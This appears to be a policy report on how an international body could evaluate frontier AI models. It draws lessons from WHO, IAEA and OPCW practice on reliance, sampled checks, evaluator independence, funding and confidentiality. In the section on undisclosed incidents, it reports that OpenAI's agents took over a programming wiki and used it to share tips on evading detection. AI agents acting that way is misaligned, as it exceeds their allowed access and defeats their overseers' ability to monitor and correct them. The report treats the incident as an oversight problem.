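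In 2004 WHO removed several generic HIV medicines made by two Indian companies, Cipla and Ranbaxy, from its approved list. The dossiers had passed review, but inspectors then found problems at the contract laboratories that had compared the medicines with the original drugs. Cipla's products returned to the list after new studies. Ranbaxy withdrew the rest of its HIV medicines, and in 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to US charges that included making false statements to the regulator. A former Ranbaxy employee had alerted the authorities. WHO's assessors could hardly have discovered from the dossiers alone that someone had made up or mishandled the data.

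WHO also saves work by using another authority's assessment instead of repeating it, a practice called regulatory reliance. If a regulator that WHO trusts has already approved a medicine, WHO does a much shorter review. WHO can in turn share its own reports confidentially with poorer countries' regulators, which then aim to decide within 90 days. Reliance can be very fast in an emergency. WHO listed Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use ten days after the European Union authorized it on 21 December 2020.

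Relying on another organization's evaluation also spreads its mistakes. Aviation regulators around the world accepted the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work. Two crashes then killed 346 people. If an AI body relied on one national institute's tests, it would miss whatever those tests missed, and so would every government that relied on the body.

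An AI version of prequalification could copy the standard dossier, the regular sessions with borrowed assessors and the site visits, but not the timetable, because AI time horizons will grow more than fivefold in 270 days if they keep doubling every 3.6 months. The body would have to review most of the dossier while the company was still developing the model, and leave only the final test results for the weeks before release.

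### Disclosure to the OECD and the EU

The main international scheme for AI disclosure is a questionnaire run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD launched it in February 2025 as the reporting framework for a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Companies answer questions in seven areas, such as how they identify risks, protect their models and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them. Governments and the OECD set the questions, while companies decide whether to take part and how much detail to give. The answers help readers compare companies' stated policies, but they can't show whether the companies follow them.

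Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to disclose more. They send the AI Office a model report, normally by the time they release a model in the EU. The report describes the model, its risks and safeguards, and the results of internal and external tests, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission oversaw the writing of the code, but each company drafts its own safety framework and decides within it how much risk to accept. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way, and can expect more questions.

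Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents as well as receive them. If the documents don't settle the matter, it can test the model under the powers described earlier. It can then require changes, restrict sales or order the company to withdraw the model. It can also begin with a formal dialogue and make any promises the company makes there legally binding. The law sets the terms, and the Office can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

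The Office used the first of these powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the "simple" requests more complicated than their name suggests. The replies could keep much of the safety unit, which has about 40 staff, busy for weeks. The Office also now has a lead scientific adviser, a post it had struggled to fill.

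OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU AI Office some documents about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office found the documents insufficient and then sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, so the Office may have to show that it does before it can act on what it learns.

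The Office's position had been much weaker when Anthropic revealed its Mythos model earlier in the year. The Commission couldn't yet compel developers to answer questions or provide access to a model, so Anthropic decided which European officials could examine Mythos and how closely. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which also supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. Virkkunen told Parliament that, starting in August, developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access.

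### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leading companies promised outsiders much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators who would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Kalkar and colleagues recount that OpenAI made a similar commitment that month.

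Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR began work in October, and that Anthropic was also using SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic could require some redactions.

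The first results show what such access adds. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, a view that someone with only the public report could not have reached with any confidence.

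Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is helpful but overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas METR is at Anthropic on terms that Anthropic agreed to voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would cover audits and embedded evaluators, which would bring them closer to the banking model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that some developers have published their own principles for outside assessments. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

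Embedding also takes up evaluators, who are scarce. Six evaluators are about a sixth of METR's team of 35. If six companies each took in a team of six, they would need 36 evaluators, as many as the international body needed to test 24 models a year in the base case. The $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture could increase the supply. Over five years, it comes to $400 million a year, enough for 800 people at $500,000 each, though much of it will surely go to other things. Those people would work for a company's contractor, and some of them might otherwise have joined a public body.

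An international organization could get much of the benefit with far fewer staff by placing one person in each embedded team. That person could see the evidence, question the rest of the team and tell the organization whether it should rely on the team's report. Covering six companies would take six people, plus colleagues to relieve them. The companies would have to agree, though, and none of their promises so far includes a place for an international body.

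### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the signatories consider it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and describes part of the deal as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

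The White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start a month before those standards are set. The White House and the companies agreed the terms, and the companies will hire the auditors, which raises the question of who should pay evaluators. Trump also plans a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

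Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", so its arrangement with METR may already satisfy it. Other companies could hire an accounting firm to check whether they followed their own procedures. Both would count as outside scrutiny, but only work like METR's would give a government much information about what a model can do. An international body that wanted to use these audits would have to ask for the auditors' names, the methods they used and the access they had.

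### Checking a random sample of claims

An evaluation body cannot check everything developers say. Suppose it receives 24 model reports a year, each with 50 verifiable claims, such as a test score or a statement that the company monitors all its agents. If each check takes two person-weeks, checking all 1,200 claims would take 2,400 person-weeks, or about 91 staff on the earlier assumption that each staff member contributes 26.4 person-weeks a year. Checking 45 claims would take 90 person-weeks, or between three and four staff.

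A random sample of 45 is more powerful than it sounds. If a share f of the claims is false, each check catches a false claim with probability d, and the body makes n checks, then

P(finding at least one false claim) = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are false, perfect checks of 45 claims have a 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%, chance of catching at least one false claim. If each check catches a false claim only half the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.975⁴⁵, or about 68%.

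| False claims | Chance that a check catches one | Number of checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 45 | 90% |
| 5% | 50% | 45 | 68% |
| 5% | 50% | 91 | 90% |
| 1% | 100% | 45 | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 45 | 20% |
| 5% | 100% | 8 (one company's share) | 34% |

Better access raises the catch rate in the second column. An evaluator who can use only the public model may have little chance of disproving a claim about how the company monitors its agents, while one with the logs might settle it in a day. On these figures, raising the catch rate from 50% to 100% has the same effect as doubling the number of checks, and it may cost much less.

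The last row of the table poses a problem for a small staff. If 45 checks are spread over six companies, each company gets only seven or eight, and one with 5% false claims has a two-in-three chance of escaping notice that year. To have a 90% chance of catching each such company, the body would need to do 45 checks per company, or 270 in all, which would take about 20 staff.

Reading the reports also takes staff. If three people spend two weeks on each, 24 reports take 144 person-weeks, or five to six staff. A body that read every report and checked 45 claims across the industry would then need about nine people, a quarter of the 36 evaluators in the base case. One that checked 45 claims at each of six companies would need about 26. This work would not replace testing, but nine people is a realistic size for a new organization in its first year or two.

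If 60 of the 1,200 claims were false, 45 perfect checks would find only two or three of them on average. Sampling works mainly because a company can't predict which claims the body will choose, so it has to keep evidence for all of them. The body should draw the sample after the company has submitted its report. A serious false claim should lead to a much wider check of that company, because otherwise the company could correct the one error and carry on.

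The body should check a short list of critical claims every time and sample the rest, because a false statement that nobody has stolen the model matters much more than a miscounted survey answer. This takes more work than sampling alone, but it addresses the formula's biggest simplification, which is treating all false claims alike.

### What the company leaves out

Random checks fail when the developer chooses what to declare, because the formula gives only the chance of finding a false claim among those in the report. If a company leaves out its worst incidents and writes only true statements, f is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many checks the body makes.

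OpenAI had a case of this kind over the summer. Nolan reports that researchers discovered an earlier episode, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on avoiding detection. Testing a sample of OpenAI's published claims would not have uncovered this, because OpenAI had published no claim about it.

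In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, the IAEA and its members drew up the Additional Protocol, which they approved in 1997. States that accept it declare much more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places.

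AI companies have similar freedom to choose what they disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Longer reports don't solve this and may make it worse, because readers have more true but unimportant statements to get through.

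The simplest remedy is for the body to write the questions. WHO's assessors can easily spot a gap in a medicine dossier because they know which sections it should contain. An AI questionnaire could ask for every serious incident since the last report, every model used internally above a certain capability level, and every dangerous-capability test the company started, including those it abandoned. A senior executive would sign a statement that the lists were complete. Any omission would make that statement false, and a body with legal powers could punish the company for it.

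Companies could also register their safety tests before running them. Leading medical journals have required this of clinical trials since 2005, because drug companies tended to publish the trials that went well. The body could then ask about any registered AI test with no published result. A company could still test in secret first and register only the tests it expected to pass, so registration would work better alongside records of how the company used its computers. Krawec considers a compulsory inventory of data centre hardware sound in principle but hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the authority to demand one.

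A signed list of incidents is also difficult to verify, because evaluators can't sample an incident that was left off it. METR acknowledged this limit after its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), saying that its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. Embedded evaluators are more likely to hear about an unreported incident, but they too may learn of it only if an employee tells them. The AI Office has a channel for whistleblowers, and an international body would need its own, staffed by at least two people who can protect a source and understand a technical complaint.

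## Keeping evaluators independent

A company can get a lenient report without lying to its evaluators. It can choose who they are, pay them, limit what they see, edit what they publish, or let them hope for a job later. Governments and donors can do some of the same things. Even evaluators whom nobody has pressured may all overlook the same danger, because they trained together and worry about the same things.

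| Independence from | Lever | What can go wrong | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Appointment | The company picks a lenient evaluator | The international body assigns evaluators |
| The developer | Pay | Evaluators want repeat business | Companies pay into a common fund |
| The developer | Access | The company shuts out a critic | A neutral arbitrator settles disputes |
| The developer | Publication | The company removes bad news | The contract guarantees publication from the start |
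| The developer | Future employment | Evaluators try to please a future employer | A waiting period before they can join the company |
| The evaluator's government, or the developer's | Appointment | A state recalls or refuses an evaluator | International contracts and a limit on refusals |
| Funders | Pay | A large donor threatens to leave | A cap on each payer's share, and a reserve |
| Shared professional opinion | Appointment and publication | Like-minded people miss the same danger | A second team with a different background, and published dissent |

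Developers have the most direct leverage over outside evaluators through access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that people who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators list the evidence they need before testing starts, and that an arbitrator settle any dispute with the company. If evidence were still missing, the evaluators could report that they had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding it. An international body would struggle to set up an arbitrator that American or Chinese companies had to obey, but it could adopt the rule on missing evidence on its own.

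Evaluators can most easily get the right to publish before anyone knows what they will find. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI assessment in the Global South, therefore advises funders to write publication into the contract. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report is a weaker version of the same protection.

### Industry ties and the 2009 flu pandemic

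WHO learned how damaging undisclosed ties can be after it declared a flu pandemic on 11 June 2009. Some governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration was worth a great deal to manufacturers. The virus was milder than governments had feared, and many of them had vaccine left over.

A year later, the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidelines on flu vaccines and drugs had received payments from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which made the main drugs. The scientists had declared these ties in other publications, but WHO had not published the ties with the guidelines. WHO also kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret, apart from the chair's, until the pandemic ended in August 2010. It said this protected the members from outside pressure.

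In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy expert, found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It criticized WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and for lacking strong, open procedures on conflicts of interest. The review probably couldn't have ruled out subtler influence, since an adviser paid by a company may sincerely believe that its drug works. But WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing a list of names and payments in 2009.

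WHO now names the members of its emergency committees. Experts declare their interests from the previous four years, and WHO publishes the names and short biographies of many of them before they meet, so that outsiders can object. Since 2016 it has refused staff seconded from companies. Tucker and colleagues compare WHO's practice with that of the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the UN's climate panel, where a committee reviews declarations in confidence. The European model suits AI better, because outsiders are more likely than a small secretariat to spot a consultancy or a grant that an expert forgot to mention.

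### Jobs before and after an evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that nobody evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares. This would affect many people who come from developers, which often pay staff partly in shares. They also want to stop evaluation firms from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law has restricted auditors since 2002. They propose no rule on the jobs evaluators take afterwards.

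That is a serious gap, because an evaluator earning $134,000 in Vienna could earn several times as much at a developer. Other fields have rules that an AI body could copy. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. UN staff who handle purchasing face a similar one-year ban on joining suppliers they dealt with. Under American accounting rules, a company that hires a member of its audit team as its finance chief generally has to find another auditor for a year, so the restriction falls on the company rather than the person who moves.

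A paid waiting period would be affordable. In the earlier example of a body with 60 posts and a seven-year limit, between eight and nine people leave each year. If four of them wanted to join developers, and the body paid each a new P-4's salary for a year while they waited, it would cost

4 × $134,000 = $536,000 a year.

A one-year cooling-off period before joining a developer would hurt evaluators more than the body. AI time horizons grow about tenfold a year at the current pace, so evaluators who spent that year away from frontier models would fall out of date, and good candidates might refuse the job as a result. Six months would probably be long enough to make an evaluator's knowledge of the hidden tests much less useful to a developer. The wait wouldn't remove the temptation to please a future employer, so the body should also recheck any recent report on a company by an evaluator who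 leaves to join it.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Brundage and colleagues write that AI assessment organizations get most of their funding from philanthropy and frontier companies, and warn that competition for the companies' payments could lead auditors to approve systems without real scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors believed the ratings.

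Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund to break this link. A law would make developers pay a fee in advance, scaled to the work their models require. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and a committee would check their competence, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but couldn't choose a replacement.

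The administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

The fees needn't be large. A body with 60 staff would need $18 million a year if each person cost $300,000, including offices and computing. Six companies splitting this equally would pay $3 million each, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend about $200 million a year on embedded evaluation. But if one of the six stopped paying, the body would lose a sixth of its income. A rule that no payer may supply more than 10% of the body's income would require at least ten payers. There may not be ten frontier companies, so governments might have to pay part of the cost.

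The design also depends on a legislature that can compel payment, which an international body doesn't have. Its member countries could each pass a law requiring payment, but the fund would work only if the countries where the developers are based did so. A voluntary alternative is the trust through which Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on removing content. Meta's first contribution was $130 million to cover six years, which it can't take back, though the board still depends on Meta for further money. An AI body could similarly ask companies for several years' nonrefundable fees in advance. Brundage and colleagues mention other options, such as payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI, and note that little evidence shows which works best.

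### WHO's dependence on a few funders

Government money would not make a body independent either. WHO is funded by compulsory dues from its member states and by voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others, who earmark most of what they give for particular purposes. In May 2025 the members agreed to raise their dues by 20%. Dues would then cover about a third of the $4.2 billion budget for 2026–2027 with the American share, but only about a quarter without it. Donors have to supply the rest, so they have a large say in what WHO does.

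The United States had been WHO's largest funder, providing 15% to 20% of its income in recent years, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. As a result, WHO cut its planned budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion, merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and lost about a quarter of its staff, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Reuters and the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo.

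Other countries have not filled the gap. China is now the biggest payer of compulsory dues, but its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that there was no record of payment 17 months later. Germany plans further cuts to its global health funding, though its compulsory WHO dues will rise slightly (Sassmannshausen, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*, 2026). Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's head, denied in September that the organization was in crisis and said no new round of cuts was coming, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). That may well be true, since WHO had already made the painful cuts.

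An AI body would be more exposed, because the country likely to pay the most is also home to most of the companies the body would test. The UN scale caps any member's share at 22%. If the United States paid that share of an $18 million budget, it would owe about $4 million a year. With an $8 million reserve, the body could publish an unwelcome finding about an American model and operate for two years without American dues. WHO could hardly save enough to cover two years of American dues, but a small organization could do so before its first controversial report.

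### How states accept and refuse inspectors

States can also influence an international body by deciding which of its staff to let in. The IAEA's Director General gives a state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each inspector he or she proposes. Under the standard agreement that accompanies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the state has 30 days to answer, and the IAEA can send only inspectors the state has accepted. The state can later withdraw its acceptance. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors.

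The Additional Protocol makes delay harder. A state that doesn't reject an inspector within three months has accepted that person, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who specialized in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced group assigned to it. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). A few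 months later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the country had accepted 120 inspectors, Iran International reported. Even if that number was right, we can't tell from it how many of them knew enrichment plants well.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board called on Iran in June 2024 to reverse the decision, and Eslami refused. In November, Iran provisionally agreed to consider four other experienced inspectors. The Board then passed another critical resolution, and on 16 December Iran turned down all four, citing events before the meeting. Iran therefore used its choice of inspectors to respond to a vote by governments that the inspectors did not control.

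Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors return to undamaged sites, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that by 19 November 2026 the IAEA had still not seen the bombed sites and could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. In the previous quarter, it had inspected only the Bushehr power plant. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports Iran's reply that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it is under threat of attack. Iran's ambassador said that holding Iran responsible blames the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster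 Press TV.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage takes the bombing as evidence that a credible inspectorate is useful but can't prevent a crisis on its own. That seems right, but Brundage goes too far in suggesting that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, since Iran told the agency in writing in 2024 that some of its results were "not correct".

A right to refuse individual evaluators would do even more damage in AI. A body with two people in each specialty would have no one left to test biology if a government rejected both biologists. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a state can object to names on the OPCW's list but can't remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of an inspection. An AI body could also treat a state's silence for ten days as acceptance, limit each state to one or two refusals a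 year, and publish the reasons given. States would still want some right of refusal, and they could reasonably insist on one after the intelligence scandal in Iraq.

### What the Uppsala data show about inspectors

Many arms control agreements avoid this problem by having no international inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts the 99 verification mechanisms in a Uppsala University database by who does the inspecting. The mechanisms are from agreements dating from 1959 to 2015.

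| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements among several parties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

Two rival states can send inspectors to each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet factory for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A hundred states doing this would need thousands of separate arrangements, so larger groups are more likely to use an institution.

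Challenge verifications are checks that someone demands because of a suspicion. Institutions were responsible for 9 of the 13, although they ran only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters when the parties are adversaries.

Thirteen cases can't support much of a conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. They aren't a random sample, because one treaty can contain several mechanisms, and its drafters may have wanted both an institution and a right of challenge for the same reason. The database also counts the mechanisms that agreements provide for, not how often they are used. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no state has ever requested one.

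Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, count 33 for the same 99 mechanisms. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, but their recommendations differ. Chennery and colleagues would start with government oversight of AI laboratories and build an international inspectorate later, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral inspectorate. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, since states rarely accuse a country that a great power protects.

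The data only partly support the worry that a body with nearly universal membership would gain legitimacy but lose access because its most reluctant member could weaken the rules for everyone. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions got access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors could examine particular items more closely. AI evaluation needs close examination, since a tour of a data centre reveals very little about a model. A broad body could protect its access by letting every state join and see the findings, but allowing states with frontier developers to vote on the rules only if they accept testing. Those states might then stay out, leaving the body with legitimacy but no access to the models it most needs to test.

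### Whether governments should oversee companies first

The Uppsala data aren't very relevant to the advice to begin with governments testing domestic companies, because the database contains no relationships of that kind. States that inspect each other have reason to be suspicious, but a government may want a domestic company it tests to succeed.

The practical case for relying on governments is better. They already have power over companies in their territory, as the EU's AI Office has shown since August. The US government acted even faster in June 2026, when, as Tucker and colleagues recount, a Commerce Department order made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. No international body could have done that. But the US government imposed and lifted the order at its own discretion, and users in other countries had no say in either decision.

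National oversight can therefore come first, but it should include international evaluators. A government could let one or two evaluators from an international body join its tests from the beginning, before it has a reputation to defend. Otherwise, countries without a frontier developer would have to wait years for any independent evidence, and by then the national testers would have chosen the methods that everyone else is expected to trust.

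### The dispute over the UN panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". Her objection is weak against this panel, which can only review research and includes two American academics, but it would be stronger against a body that could test models.

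Tucker and colleagues criticize the panel for naming its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without publishing the amounts, any conditions or the members' individual interests. They stress that this is no evidence of improper influence, but they want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear separation between the scientists and the UN office that supports them. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

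Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Oweke says those countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. By Oweke's account, nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should be kept at a distance.

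The panel's defenders have a reasonable case. Guterres argued that it would give every country rigorous, independent science, whatever its technical capacity. Its members serve as individuals, and four of them can't outvote the other 36. Looser ties to governments also save time. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and Oweke notes that its assessments take six to seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. None of this justifies keeping the members' interests private, though. Publishing them would take almost no effort and would answer the critics' easiest complaint.

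### When evaluators think alike

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel's first report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar complaint about American laws on outside evaluation, and warn of a "monoculture" among evaluators. They want more attention to everyday harms, which several of them work on, so they have professional commitments too.

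Shared opinions are costly because they make a second opinion worth much less. Suppose that each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each evaluator's 20% comes from a blind spot that all three share. With s as the chance of the shared blind spot, p as the chance that an evaluator misses the danger for some other reason, and n as the number of evaluators, then

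P(all miss) = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

If s is 10% and p is about 11%, the result is just over 10%, more than twelve times as high. Hiring ten more people from the same background would barely change that result.

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can't fix this, because nobody has an interest to declare. The body could hide the developer's name from the people marking a model's answers, as some forensic laboratories hide details of a case from their analysts, though they may recognize a model by its style. It could also publish disagreements in full. The panel's first report notes only that no member endorses every point, so a government can't learn from it what the members disagreed about. When the body repeats an important evaluation, it could give the work to people from another field, such as hospital safety or fraud investigation, with one experienced AI evaluator to help them run the model.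 They would probably be slower and make some elementary mistakes, but they would be less likely to miss the same things as the first team.

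## Protecting confidential information

A second team can check the first team's work only if it sees the same evidence, and everyone who sees the evidence could leak it. If developers and governments expect leaks, developers will show evaluators less and governments will withhold their intelligence. But if an international body keeps everything secret, outsiders have to trust its findings without checking them, much as they now have to trust the companies'.

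### What evaluators learn that others want

The secrets an evaluator may hold differ in who would suffer from a leak and in how long they need protection.

| Secret | Who would suffer from a leak | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The developer, and the victims of anyone who removes the safeguards | Until equally capable models are freely available |
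| Training methods | The developer, whose rivals could catch up | Probably a year or two |
| Security weaknesses | The developer, its users and anyone a hijacked model could attack | Until the developer fixes them |
| Dangerous biological or chemical detail | The public everywhere | Indefinitely |
| Private test questions | The evaluators, and governments that rely on the scores | Until the evaluators replace them |
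| A state's classified knowledge | That state and its intelligence sources | Often decades |

Weights are the most valuable item in the table, but evaluators of closed models seldom hold them. A thief is more likely to steal an evaluator's access key to a version of the model without safeguards. Until the developer cancelled it, the key would be nearly as useful as the weights to someone planning an attack.

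Test questions are unusual because the body has to keep them secret from the developer. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement protects only the developer's secrets, so an access agreement should bind both sides, with the developer promising not to record the questions or train on them.

### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex, partly because chemical companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets. Under the annex, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Information is confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could damage that state or the Convention's operation. The OPCW classifies confidential information as "Restricted" if a leak would be prejudicial, "Protected" if it would do substantial damage, and "Highly Protected" if it would do serious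 damage.

Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whatever their rank, need clearance and a work-related reason to read a confidential file. Their job descriptions set out what they may see. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing someone to see confidential information about that state. Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements, which last for their employment and five years afterwards. The OPCW keeps its classified data on a network with no outside connection.

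An AI body should set a separate confidentiality period for each type of secret. Five years would be too long for most of today's training methods, which will be obsolete or widely known by then, and too short for a working recipe for a pathogen, which will still be just as dangerous.

During a challenge inspection, the host state may also protect confidential information by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. If an AI developer logged off its computers, inspectors would have nothing to inspect, so the access agreement would have to list what the company may hide.

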